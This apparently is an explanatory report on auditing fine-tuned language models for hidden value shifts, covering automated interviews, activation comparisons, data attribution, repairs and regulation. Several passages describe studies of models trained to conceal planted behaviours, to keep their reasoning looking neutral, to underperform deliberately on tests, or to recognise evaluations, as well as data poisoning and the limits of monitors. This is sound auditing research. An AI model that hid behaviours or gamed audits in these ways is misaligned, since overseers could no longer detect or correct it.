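Auditors can look for a slant in the reasoning that many models write before they answer, but neutral reasoning doesn't prove that the answers are neutral. In an experiment in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), a model answered political questions while impersonating a Democrat, a Republican or a radical Republican. Each role changed how often it agreed with the statements. When it was also instructed to make its reasoning appear neutral, the reasoning never mentioned the role, but the answers changed as much as before or more. A fine-tuned model has no such instruction, so it might not hide an influence in this way.

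### Automated interviews

Another model can question the suspect model for much longer than a person would. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They gave each copy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or opposition to AI regulation. Some copies learned the behaviour from conversations that demonstrated it, and others from documents that described it. The team then trained every copy, in one of two ways, not to admit the behaviour, which produced 56 models in total.

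The interviewer, Claude Haiku 4.5, could set the system prompt and hold long conversations, then made ten guesses about the planted behaviour. An interview succeeded if any guess matched, which is a generous standard. The table shows the success rate with different query tools.

| What the interviewer had besides ordinary chat | Successful interviews |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Batches of raw text for the model to continue | 58.0% |
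| Batches of conversations in which the model wrote the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Batches of answers whose opening words were already filled in | 51.6% |
| Conversations from Petri, a general-purpose auditing program | 30.9% |

An auxiliary model wrote the prompts in batches of 20 or 100 varied prompts, and the interviewer read all the responses. The same three techniques brought no improvement when the interviewer had to write each prompt itself. An auditor should therefore generate many different prompts automatically instead of relying on an interviewer to think of good ones.

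Having a model write the user's messages can reveal what its training conversations were about. One model had been deliberately trained to give researchers at Anthropic only positive feedback. When it wrote the user's part, it invented users who claimed to work at Anthropic, which led the interviewer to the behaviour in 14 of 16 interviews. The model had been trained to imitate only the assistant's messages, but it had also learned something about the users. A model trained on questions about taxes or country music might similarly produce such questions when writing the user's part, though Sheshadri and colleagues did not test this.

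Interviews can also reveal behaviour that nobody planted. When the team searched 11,060 interview transcripts for such behaviour, they found that some models kept writing after their own answer and invented the user's reply. They traced this to an error in one kind of training data, where on average 11% of the examples presented a user's message as the answer to imitate. But invented replies are much easier to notice than a slight political shift to the right.

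Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their interviewer, which talked only to the fine-tuned models, may have reported oddities that the original Llama model already had.

### Comparing answers with the original model

Comparing the fine-tuned and original models on identical prompts becomes much more sensitive if the provider also reveals the probabilities of the next tokens. Suppose that the probability of agreeing with a statement falls from 0.62 to 0.58. To have an 80% chance of noticing this from the answers alone, the auditor would need

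n = 2 × 0.24 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.04² ≈ 2,350

answers from each model, where 0.24 is the variance of a yes-or-no answer with a probability near 0.6. With access to the probabilities, one query to each model is enough. The saving applies only to a single statement, so a whole topic still requires many.

### Shifts confined to certain contexts

A model's stances may change only for some users or on some occasions. If the shift in a context is d and a fraction f of the questions involve that context, the average shift is

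Δ̄ = f × d.

Suppose that fine-tuning moved answers 0.30 to the right, but only when the user writes in Spanish, and that 8 of the auditor's 200 questions are in Spanish. The average shift across all 200 questions is 0.04 × 0.30 = 0.012. If the shifts on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is 0.014, which is larger than the average shift, so the audit would not detect it.

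The eight Spanish questions alone have a standard error of 0.20 / √8 ≈ 0.07, so the shift on them is more than four standard errors from zero. This would be significant even after a correction for 25 separate contexts, which raises the threshold to about 3.1 standard errors. Eight questions are still very few, so the auditor should confirm the result with new ones. No analysis could find the shift if the audit had no Spanish questions.

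The contexts worth varying include the topic, the language, the user's persona and the stated date. Language matters a great deal even in unaltered models. In *Clash of Languages*, Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues (2026) had 11 models write roughly 74,000 passages on 14 sociopolitical topics in 16 languages. They measured where each model's neutral passages lay between its passages for and against a position. Prompt language explained about five times as much of the systematic variation as the choice of model did. The pattern was also similar across models, so a model that leans differently in Spanish and English has not necessarily been altered. The auditor has to compare the fine-tuned model's Spanish answers with those of the original model.

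A persona can be a stated profession, age, nationality or political identity. The relevant detail can be as small as a woman's name, as with the students that answered in French only when a prompt contained one. Dates are easy to overlook because the software may add them to the prompt. The standard prompt format for Llama 3.3, for instance, inserts a date before the system prompt, so a model could in principle learn to behave differently on different dates.

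Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since ten topics, five languages, four personas and three dates already make 600. The auditor can instead give each prompt a random topic, language, persona and date. With 2,000 prompts, each language gets about 400 and each persona about 500, which is enough to find a shift of about 0.03 tied to any one of them. But each full combination gets only three or four prompts, so a shift that appears only when four particular features occur together would probably go unnoticed.

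Lamerton and Roger's questions and automated interviews detected a model's context-dependent loyalty to one politician only when the auditor already knew which politician to ask about.

### Comparing internal activity

An auditor who has the weights of both models can compare their activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found that this comparison can reveal the subject of the training data even when the test text is unrelated to it. Their method has five steps.

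1. Run both models on the opening words of 10,000 ordinary web texts and record the activity in a middle layer. The activity at each token is a long list of numbers.
2. Subtract the original model's activity from the fine-tuned model's, and average over the texts. For token position j, this gives

 δⱼ = mean over texts of (activity after training − activity before training).

Minder and colleagues averaged the difference between the original and fine-tuned models' internal activity across texts, at each of the first five positions. Averaging removes most of what is specific to any one text and leaves what training changed everywhere. The difference can then be translated into words, for example by inserting it into a prompt that makes a model repeat whatever it receives and seeing which tokens become likely. Adding a scaled-up version of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activity while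 it answers ordinary requests exaggerates what it learned, and its answers start to resemble the training data. Another model can then use these results to form a hypothesis about the training and test it with a few prompts to both models.

The team applied this to 33 fine-tuned models built from seven original models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Most had been trained on false facts or bad advice. One was a student trained on number lists from a teacher model with a preference for cats. The words recovered from that student included "cat" and "kitty", and when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its exaggerated answer was about a cosy cat coffee. The investigating model identified the preference without sending any prompts. Reading the training data would not have revealed it, though this result comes from only one student.

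| What the investigating model had | Broad objective identified | Detailed description |
|---|---|---|
| Activity comparison and 5 prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activity comparison only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 prompts only | 39% | 1% |

The 91% is of limited use to someone auditing values, because for models trained on bad advice, the investigator could pass just by naming the subject, such as medicine. If an auditor recovered words such as "market" and "tax" from a model trained on right-leaning economics answers, they would still not know which way the model had moved, since left-leaning or balanced answers might well produce the same words.

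A clean control model trained on balanced answers to the same questions could help, because it should share the changes caused by the subject matter. Sun and colleagues found some support for this in poisoned models. Internal activity gave them no advantage over outputs when they compared it only with the original model's. After they added clean fine-tuned models to the comparison, the poisoned task was among the top three suspects for all 108 models.

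An auditor may not have the exact model that was fine-tuned. Minder and colleagues tested this case by comparing ten fine-tuned assistants with the base model from before assistant training. The investigator did about as well as it had with the exact original.

### Why mixed training data leaves weaker traces

Minder and colleagues warn that their models were unusually easy to interpret. Each model's training examples all shared one subject, so the model could fit them better by keeping that subject active all the time. To test this, they reset the activity along δ to its original level and left the rest unchanged. All three models they tested became worse at predicting their training data, and two became better at predicting ordinary web text. The traces therefore seem to be a form of overfitting, in which a model learns features of its training set that don't help elsewhere.

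Mixing in unrelated data weakened the traces. Adding one example of ordinary web text for every ten training examples had a substantial effect, and with equal amounts the investigator's average grade was no higher than 2 out of 5. Mixing also made one of the three models learn much less of the intended false facts, but the reduction was considerably smaller in the other two, so a model can still learn the material when the traces are weak. Ordinary assistant training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace.

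This is a problem for auditing value shifts because companies often mix their data. Graham and colleagues' left-leaning economics data still shifted the model's answers after it was diluted with other data. Nobody has tested whether that model's activity would have revealed the cause, but the results on false facts suggest that it might not. If an activity comparison finds nothing, the auditor still has to ask the model questions.

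An auditor with access to the weights can also train the suspect model briefly towards a behaviour and measure how quickly it learns. In theory, a model that already has the behaviour in some hidden form should learn it faster. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) extends earlier work on this idea to more models and to open-ended answers, and finds that the result depends heavily on how many parameters the training can change. The auditor has to name the behaviour in advance, so the test is better for checking a specific suspicion than for searching for unknown behaviours.

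### Putting internal activity into words

Minder and colleagues' comparison mostly produces single words and exaggerated answers. Newer methods produce whole sentences. One of these is the activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activity. It needs labelled training examples, which limit what it can reliably report.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method that needs no labels. One copy of a model receives a piece of internal activity and describes it in text. Another copy sees only the text and tries to reconstruct the activity. Training rewards both for a close match, and the reward can be written as

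r = −2(1 − cos θ),

where θ is the angle between the original and the reconstructed activity. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, an unrelated one −2 and an opposite one −4. The idea is that a description must contain real information about the activity if another model can rebuild the activity from it.

This reward does not require every statement in the description to be true. Anthropic reports that the descriptions sometimes contain made-up details about the text the model was reading, and advises looking for recurring themes and confirming them by other means. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) found that with more training, descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also contain more unsupported details. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) found that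 long training can make the method worse at some auditing tasks. Bazzani and Mossing also developed versions that produce fewer false statements.

Descriptions of this kind could help with two problems in measuring stances. First, models adapt their political answers to who seems to be asking. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the descriptions can reveal what a model has inferred about a user, such as gender or occupation, so they might also reveal what it has inferred about the user's politics. Second, a model may recognise a test. On a standard programming benchmark, the descriptions indicated that Claude had recognised the evaluation on 26% of the problems, compared with less than 1% of ordinary conversations. A well-known political questionnaire may be just as recognisable.

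Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, applied the method to the difference between a fine-tuned model and its original. They could reuse a describer trained on the original for lightly fine-tuned versions, which saves a lot of computing, but not for a version trained much further on code.

Some of the most informative activity came from the tokens before the user's message, such as the system prompt, so an auditor can look for traces of training there without knowing what to ask the model. These tokens may be especially worth checking in student models trained on number lists, since one such student's preference for wolves depended mostly on the word "Qwen" in its system prompt.

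The team also compared four approaches on three models trained on harmful advice. A judge graded each audit from 1 to 5.

| Approach | Average grade |
|---|---|
| Activity comparison of Minder and colleagues | 3.55 |
| Activation oracles | 3.18 |
| Natural language autoencoders | 2.67 |
| Five prompts to each model | 1.80 |

The autoencoders did worse partly because their descriptions tended to start with the style of a text, such as a blog article, and mention its subject only in passing. The investigating model then treated the style as the main finding. Oracles did best on the model trained on financial advice, but autoencoders beat them on the one trained on medical advice, so three models are too few for a firm ranking.

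Other tools in this family are less mature. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) present an improved way to translate the concepts in a model's intermediate layers into words, but they ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026) describes the Anthropic interpretability team's shift towards safety work with nearer-term benefits. One reason is that recent models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their output reveals less. Tools that turn a model's internal activity into text now underlie monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models, but the team considers these tools too unreliable to be a primary line of defence, so an auditor should treat their output as hypotheses to test by questioning the model.

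### Which tools succeed in blind audits

In a blind audit, auditors know that a model may have a planted objective but not what it is. In the exercise run by Marks and colleagues, three of the four teams found the objective, which was to get high scores in ways the model's developers did not intend. In another 2025 exercise, run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, querying models was not enough to identify the ones that deliberately underperformed on tests.

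Access to the training data can make such audits much easier. Anthropic notes that the interpretability tools that succeeded in its earlier experiments did so by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the data. In a newer test, an automated auditor without access to the data had to find the hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. It succeeded 12–15% of the time with natural language autoencoders and less than 3% with other tools.

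In AuditBench, access to models' internal activity helped less than better prompting did. Five tools that used this access raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker of two kinds of concealment training. The tools made little difference on models trained on conversations, and they lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 points after the stronger concealment training.

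How a model was trained affected the success rate more than most tools did. Averaged over all the tools, interviews succeeded 51.3% of the time with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest, which was trained on conversations and had the stronger concealment training. In that group, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points. Most fine-tuning data resembles the conversations more than the documents, and covert data never describes the resulting behaviour. The lower success rates are therefore probably the better guide to how well audits would detect value shifts, although an accidental shift would involve no concealment training.

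Sheshadri and colleagues also found that good evidence often failed to help the interviewer. The interviewer ignored some tools, and it never used simple text completion in two thirds of the interviews that offered it. Other tools misled it. Pushing models towards honesty made them admit to faults they did not have, and the success rate fell to 22.3%. The interviewer also misread accurate evidence, such as when it mistook one model's growing enthusiasm during a conversation for sycophancy. A person auditing for political bias could similarly mistake a new willingness to voice opinions for a move to the right.

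### Evidence on political and moral values

Three of the AuditBench behaviours involve political or moral positions: strong concern for animal welfare, opposition to AI regulation, and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Ordinary chat revealed the concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 interviews, probably because those models withheld information from users who might harm animals. Opposition to AI regulation was much harder to find because it appeared only in discussions of specific legislation. In the easiest group of models, ordinary chat revealed it in 1 of 16 interviews, activation oracles in 14, and batches of text completions in 15. All three behaviours came from training material that openly displayed or described the position, so these results don't show how well the tools would detect a shift caused by neutral-looking data.

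Researchers have also looked for political leanings in models' internal activity. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Jingyu Hu, Mengyue Yang and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters left- and right-leaning statements on economics, diplomacy, civil liberties and society. They then trained simple classifiers to identify each statement's leaning from the models' internal activity. The best classifiers were right 92–96% of the time on average, but these figures are somewhat optimistic because they use the best layer for each model.

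Separate scales for the four subjects worked better than a single left-right scale on questions from outside the training set. A single scale can also conflate different concepts. In one Llama model, the directions for a left-wing and a right-wing concept had a correlation of 0.85 in an early layer but −0.17 in a late layer. An auditor who used the early layer might record a move to the left when the model had become more authoritarian.

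The classifiers show that a model distinguishes left-wing from right-wing statements, but they do not show which it would endorse. Adding the directions to a model's activity changed the politics of its answers, so the directions have some influence on behaviour. An auditor could measure how far fine-tuning moved a model's activity along each direction, as in screening with persona vectors, but Jingyu Hu and colleagues did not test this on models with a known value shift.

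Their work starts from the concern that a model's stated politics may differ from its internal ones. The evidence for such a gap is still limited. *Navigating the digital spectrum* cites research suggesting that models internally represent sensitive political content that they don't express. Its own preliminary check of the answers found no sign of this, and it calls for further tests. A hidden leaning matters to users only if it affects answers in some situation, so finding one is useful because it gives the auditor a reason to look for that situation.

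*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) is unusual because it tested released models as well as purpose-built ones. It found signs of censorship in the internal activity of several models, including some from China. The signal came from post-training and was absent from a matched control model, but it was modest for censorship of particular topics. The researchers do not claim that anyone installed the behaviour deliberately.

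### Methods by level of access

| Access | Method | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries to the fine-tuned model | Direct questions | Views the model states when asked | Views it denies or doesn't describe |
| Queries to the fine-tuned model | Automated interviews | Conspicuous habits, including accidental ones | Small average shifts, and whether a habit is new |
| Queries to both models | Identical prompts | Shifts on the tested topics, even small ones if token probabilities are available | Topics and contexts outside the test |
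| Queries to both models | Identical prompts with varied language, persona and date | Shifts tied to one of these features | Shifts that need a rare combination of features |
| Weights of both models | Comparison of average internal activity | The subject of narrow training data, sometimes even for number lists | Often the direction of a stance, and the effects of well-mixed data |
| Weights of both models and of clean controls | The same comparison relative to the controls | Changes beyond those that the subject normally causes | Any slant that the controls share |
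| Weights of the fine-tuned model | Descriptions of internal activity in words | Themes that the model doesn't state | Themes the description leaves out; it may also invent details |
| Weights of the fine-tuned model | Classifiers for political concepts | Left- or right-leaning content on a chosen scale | Whether the model would endorse that content |
| Weights of both models | Speed of learning in further training | A hidden behaviour that the auditor can name | Behaviours that nobody suspects |

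## Finding the cause and repairing the model

After confirming a value shift, an auditor has to find its cause before anyone tries to repair the model. If the developer drops the wrong data source, they lose useful data and the shift remains. A developer who mistakes an accident for an attack may also end a contract with an honest supplier.

### Chance, side effect or attack

Chance is the easiest explanation to test. The auditor retrains the original model on the same data with different random seeds, which determine the order of the examples and other random choices. If most of the new models don't shift, the first result came from one unlucky run, and retraining may be enough to fix it. If they all shift the same way, the data or the training procedure is responsible. A clean control model then shows how much of the shift comes from the subject, the format and the settings alone.

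Any part of the shift that doesn't also appear in the control model is probably due to a slant in the data, which may still be accidental. The model would behave the same either way, so its behaviour can't show whether the slant was deliberate. Li and colleagues distinguish backdoors from a general drift in a model's safety behaviour, but neither kind of behaviour proves a motive. The work on homeopathic learning suggests that even a trigger can arise by accident, for instance from one supplier's template.

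Evidence of intent has to come from how somebody made the dataset. The most direct evidence is a written instruction to favour one side, such as one in the system prompt of the model that wrote the data. The version history can also help, because ordinary corrections should move some answers left and others right. If nearly every revision moves answers the same way, that needs an explanation.

Selection is harder to judge. Suppose a supplier kept 10,000 of 100,000 candidate answers, and the auditor scores all of them for a suspected trait. If the selection had nothing to do with the trait, about 5,000 of the kept answers would score above the median of all 100,000, give or take 50. A count of 5,400 would be too high to attribute to chance, but it could still come from a quality filter whose grading model happened to favor the trait. The auditor should therefore compare answers that received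 the same quality grade. If the trait still predicts which ones the supplier kept, the stated filter doesn't explain the selection.

The supplier's other datasets also help identify the cause. If they all lean the same way, the most likely cause is a slanted model or a like-minded group of writers, and the supplier may not know about it. A lean that appears only in one customer's files is much more suspicious.

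### Retraining with sources left out

The most direct way to find which data caused a shift is to train the model without it. Suppose a company fine-tuned a model on its own trusted data and three purchased sources, A, B and C. Each purchased source can be in or out, which makes 2³ = 8 combinations, including the one with only the trusted data. With three seeds for each, the test takes 24 training runs.

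1. Choose the questions, the scale and the training settings in advance.
2. Start every run from the same original model. Put clean data on similar subjects in place of any source left out, so that all runs have the same length. Otherwise the removal of a harmless source could strengthen the shift, because generic data dilutes a slant.
3. Use the same three seeds for every combination.
4. Measure each model's average shift, and average over the seeds.

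The table shows invented results, where negative numbers mean a shift to the right.

| Purchased sources in the mixture | Average shift |
|---|---|
| None | −0.01 |
| A | −0.02 |
| B | −0.02 |
| C | −0.03 |
| A and B | −0.15 |
| A and C | −0.04 |
| B and C | −0.04 |
| A, B and C | −0.17 |

An auditor who only tested the sources one at a time would clear all three, since none of them alone adds more than 0.02 to the shift. An auditor who only left sources out would blame A for 0.13 and B for another 0.13, which is more than the 0.16 that all three add together. Both would miss that A and B shift the model only in combination. The size of this interaction is

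I = m(A and B) − m(A) − m(B) + m(none) = −0.15 + 0.02 + 0.02 − 0.01 = −0.12,

where m is the average shift. If the effects of A and B simply added up, I would be zero. The same calculation with C present in all four mixtures also gives −0.12, so C plays no part in the interaction.

Suppose the shift varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.03, as in the earlier example. The average of the two calculations uses all 24 runs and has a standard error of about 0.024, so the interaction is almost five standard errors from zero. With a single seed per combination, the distance would be less than three standard errors. In practice, the company can drop whichever of A and B it needs less.

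The number of combinations doubles with each additional source. Ten sources would make 1,024 combinations, or 3,072 runs at three runs each. A reasonable shortcut is to test the full mixture, the trusted data alone, each source alone and each source left out, which takes 66 runs for 22 combinations. If a source has little effect alone but leaving it out makes a large difference, it probably interacts with another source. The auditor can then test pairs of such sources.

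### Cheaper estimates of influence

Retraining can identify a source, but identifying single examples this way takes far too much compute. *LoRIF* (2026) retrained the smallest version of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, with each of 50 training sequences removed in turn. It repeated this with 50 seeds, and each seed also needed one run on the full data, for a total of 2,550 runs on a training set of only 1,024 sequences.

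Influence functions estimate the result without any retraining. As *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains, they calculate how the model would change if one example counted very slightly more in training. For a dataset of n examples, the predicted effect of removing example z on some quantity φ is

Δφ ≈ (1/n) ∇φ · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) and ∇φ describe how the example's loss and φ change with each weight, and H describes the curvature of the loss over the whole dataset. A judge's lean score cannot serve as φ, because φ has to change smoothly with the weights. An auditor could instead use the difference between the log-probabilities of the left- and right-leaning options in a forced-choice question.

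Gradient tracing, which Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids H, the part that takes the most compute. It requires copies of the model saved at different points in training, and adds up how much a step on the example would have changed φ at each one. The result describes the training that took place more than what would have happened without the example. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) makes the related point that different methods address different "what if" questions, so two methods can give different results without either being wrong.

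All these estimates have weaknesses that matter for covert data. *Under the Influence* (2026) notes that the estimated effect of removing one example is very sensitive to randomness in retraining, and that such estimates tend to miss group effects. An auditor who adds up the estimates for every example in A and B assumes there is no interaction, and that would be the central mistake in the case shown in the table.

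Removing a single training example has a measurable effect, but detecting it takes many training runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) used a related estimation method to forecast the effect of removing single examples from the training data of a small network that predicted properties of concrete. The correlation between forecast and actual results approached 90%, but only when the researchers averaged over hundreds of seeds.

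*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies of language models in which influence estimates only weakly matched the effects of removing or reweighting the examples. A good benchmark score isn't much reassurance either. Some benchmarks test whether a method ranks known supporting examples first, such as the texts that state a fact (*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, 2026), but a dataset of faintly slanted answers has no such examples.

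Influence estimates are best used to shortlist training examples that may have caused the shift. The auditor can then retrain the model twice, once without the highest-ranked examples and once without a random group of the same size. If removing the highest-ranked examples doesn't reduce the shift clearly more than removing the random ones, the ranking has not found the cause.

### How OpenAI traced its goblins

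OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes an accidental shift in the vocabulary of the company's own models. The shift was not political, but few developers have published such a full account of how they traced an unintended habit.

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began to check for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem alarming at the time.

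The increase was larger with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis showed that mentions of goblins were concentrated in responses with "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT, whose system prompt included an instruction to use playful language. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response with that personality as without it.

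The prompt explained only part of this, because the habit had grown from one model to the next. The team suspected the reinforcement learning that taught models to follow the personalities. Using Codex, its coding agent, the team compared answers that contained the creature words with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets.

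The reward applied only with the Nerdy prompt, but goblins also appeared for users who had never chosen Nerdy. During training, mentions without the prompt had risen by nearly the same proportion as mentions with it. OpenAI thinks a feedback loop then reinforced the habit. Some of the answers that models write during reinforcement learning later become fine-tuning data, so models can be trained to imitate a habit that was rewarded earlier. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, though most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

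OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, dropped the reward that favoured the creatures and removed examples containing creature words from the training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training, and it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt against mentioning the creatures. Futurism's *Creature Feature* reports that OpenAI published its explanation after the habit attracted press attention.

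The case shows that an accidental shift can begin with an unintended reward, spread beyond the setting where the reward applied, and reach a later model through its training data. Retiring the visible source did not stop the shift. The causal evidence is good but incomplete, because OpenAI reports no pair of training runs that differed only in the Nerdy reward.

The investigation was also easier than an audit of values would be, because mentions of goblins are easy to count. A slight lean to the right on criminal justice has no telltale word, so it would have been harder to notice, and a word filter could not have removed it from the data.

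### What a repair should aim for

Developers need to decide what position a repair should aim for, because "neutral" could mean at least three things, including the earlier model's position, the middle of the scale and the public's average position. Graham and colleagues' right-leaning economics data moved GPT-4.1's criminal justice score from 0.65 to about 0.33, where lower is further right. Restoring the earlier model's position would require a move of about 0.32 to the left, while reaching the middle of the scale would require about 0.17. If the public's average position were 0.45, matching it would require about 0.12. Returning the score to 0.65 would then be a full repair by the first standard and an overcorrection by the other two.

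An auditor who uses the earlier model as the standard can measure its stances and doesn't have to decide what the right politics are. Users and customers had also accepted that model, and nobody agreed to the shift. But the earlier model may have had its own slant. GPT-4.1, for example, already leaned left, so a change that made it more balanced would count as damage by this standard.

Public opinion has the advantage of coming from outside the company. If a model speaks to millions of people, it seems fair that its views should be close to theirs, and survey data makes the comparison possible. But somebody has to choose which public to use, since American and German voters differ, and opinions change from year to year. It also isn't clear what a model should do when 70% of people support a policy. It could always support the policy, support it in 70% of its answers, or report that opinion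 is divided. On factual questions, the majority can also be wrong.

Even-handed treatment means that the model should help people on both sides equally well and describe each view in terms its supporters would accept. This doesn't require identifying a correct position, and it is probably closest to what most users want. Auditors can test for it with mirrored pairs of requests, though these can miss a bias in open-ended answers. Someone also has to decide which disputes have two reasonable sides.

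When repairing an unwanted shift, the best target is usually the earlier model, because the purpose is to undo a change. Giving the model new values is a different decision that deserves its own discussion. It is also useful to test for even-handedness, which can show that the earlier model needed work too.

### Comparing the remedies

Dropping the source and retraining is the repair with the strongest evidence, because the attribution runs have already produced the repaired model. In the invented table, the model trained without A shifts by only −0.04. If the attribution runs used a smaller model, this repair requires another full training run, and the model also loses whatever useful things the source taught. Dropping the source can also overcorrect if it was offsetting another. If one source moves a model 0.20 to the right and another moves it 0.10 to the left, removing the first changes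 the net shift from −0.10 to +0.10.

Correcting with counter-examples takes less computation, since the developer only has to train the existing model a little further. The evidence is mixed, since even generic examples worked much better against the rightward economics shift than against the leftward one. Further training may also leave part of a planted behaviour in place. Li and colleagues list surviving later fine-tuning as one of attackers' usual goals, and found that defences designed for one phase of fine-tuning rarely worked against attacks from another.

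This remedy carries the greatest risk of a new slant, because examples written to oppose one view tend to express another. If the counter-examples share a template that the slanted ones lack, the model may learn to be balanced only when it sees that template. Adding the counter-examples in small batches and measuring again after each is safer than adding them all at once. Another option is to rewrite the slanted answers and train from the original model again. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* compares this with deleting the same examples or giving them more weight. Rewriting worked well against the spread of surprising keywords, though a keyword is much simpler than a stance.

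Steering during training changes the model's internal activity while it learns. It worked best against emergent misalignment, where removing a few directions from that activity throughout training eliminated the broad misbehaviour. Freezing the neurons that carry political stances across topics was much less effective. Runjin Chen and colleagues also tried adding a trait's persona vector during training, so that the model would have less need to learn the trait itself.

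All these methods require access to the weights, a new training run and a direction that corresponds to the slant. The last requirement is the hardest to meet for covert data. A direction that mixes left-wing with right-wing content, as some do in a model's early layers, could suppress legitimate answers or push the model the wrong way.

Restoring the earlier weights is the quickest and most certain remedy, if the developer kept them. If the fine-tuning trained an adapter, removing the adapter is enough. The model returns to its previous stances but loses everything useful it learned from the fine-tuning. Averaging the old and new weights partly reverses the fine-tuning, but it may not weaken the slant and the useful skills equally. Neither restoring nor averaging removes a slant that the earlier version already had.

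While any of these is under way, an instruction in the system prompt can limit the damage, as it did for the goblins in Codex. The instruction is a stopgap because it doesn't change the weights.

After the repair, the auditor should repeat the whole measurement with questions that nobody used to design the repair. The remaining shift may still be too large even if it is no longer statistically significant. Suppose it is 0.01 with a standard error of 0.014. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.04, so if the largest acceptable shift is 0.03, the audit hasn't yet shown that the repair worked.

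### Laws and standards in December 2026

*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) points out that unintended changes in a model's output can have adversarial or non-adversarial causes, including in the training data. The EU's AI Act deals with the two in separate paragraphs of Article 15 (European Commission, *Article 15*). Paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into it. Paragraph 5 covers cybersecurity and calls, where appropriate, for measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set".

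Paragraph 5 refers to "unauthorised third parties", which describes an intruder better than a contractor who slants the data it was hired to write. Neither paragraph mentions political neutrality.

These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, starts them on 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the act, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I. A system already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An ordinary chatbot is not automatically high-risk.

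The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems as voluntary guidance. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by features such as when they occur in a system's life cycle and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It gives auditors a common vocabulary for deliberate poisoning, but an unintended slant does not fit naturally into a taxonomy of attacks.

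Of the rules discussed here, only those for federal procurement address ideology directly. An executive order of July 2025 told agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued by the director of the Office of Management and Budget, turned the order into instructions for agencies. Developers must not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The ban depends on intent, so an accidental slant would not clearly break it, although the same principle requires models to be neutral and nonpartisan.

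The memo sets no numerical standard of neutrality. Agencies may ask vendors for the results of bias tests and ask resellers to disclose any fine-tuning they have done themselves. The memo's example of a bias test uses pairs of prompts on political topics, which is closest to the even-handed treatment standard. The Department of Energy (2026) passed the requirements on to its procurement staff in May. The memo expires on 11 December 2027 unless the director decides otherwise.

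The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the government, has since relaxed the requirements in its own contracts. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that the agency's new clause, effective since 19 October 2026, drops most of the language about unbiased AI principles and the ban on partisan judgments. Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may run its own tests for bias and unsolicited ideological content, and may suspend a model at any time.

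*GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, adds that the clause is a deviation from existing regulations and that formal rulemaking will follow, so the wording could still change. The clause covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data.

The duty to report is probably the most demanding provision for someone who fine-tunes such a model. Contractors must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases bias in the model's output. The duty makes no exception for accidents, and a contractor who has not measured the model's stances before and after fine-tuning will have trouble knowing when it applies.
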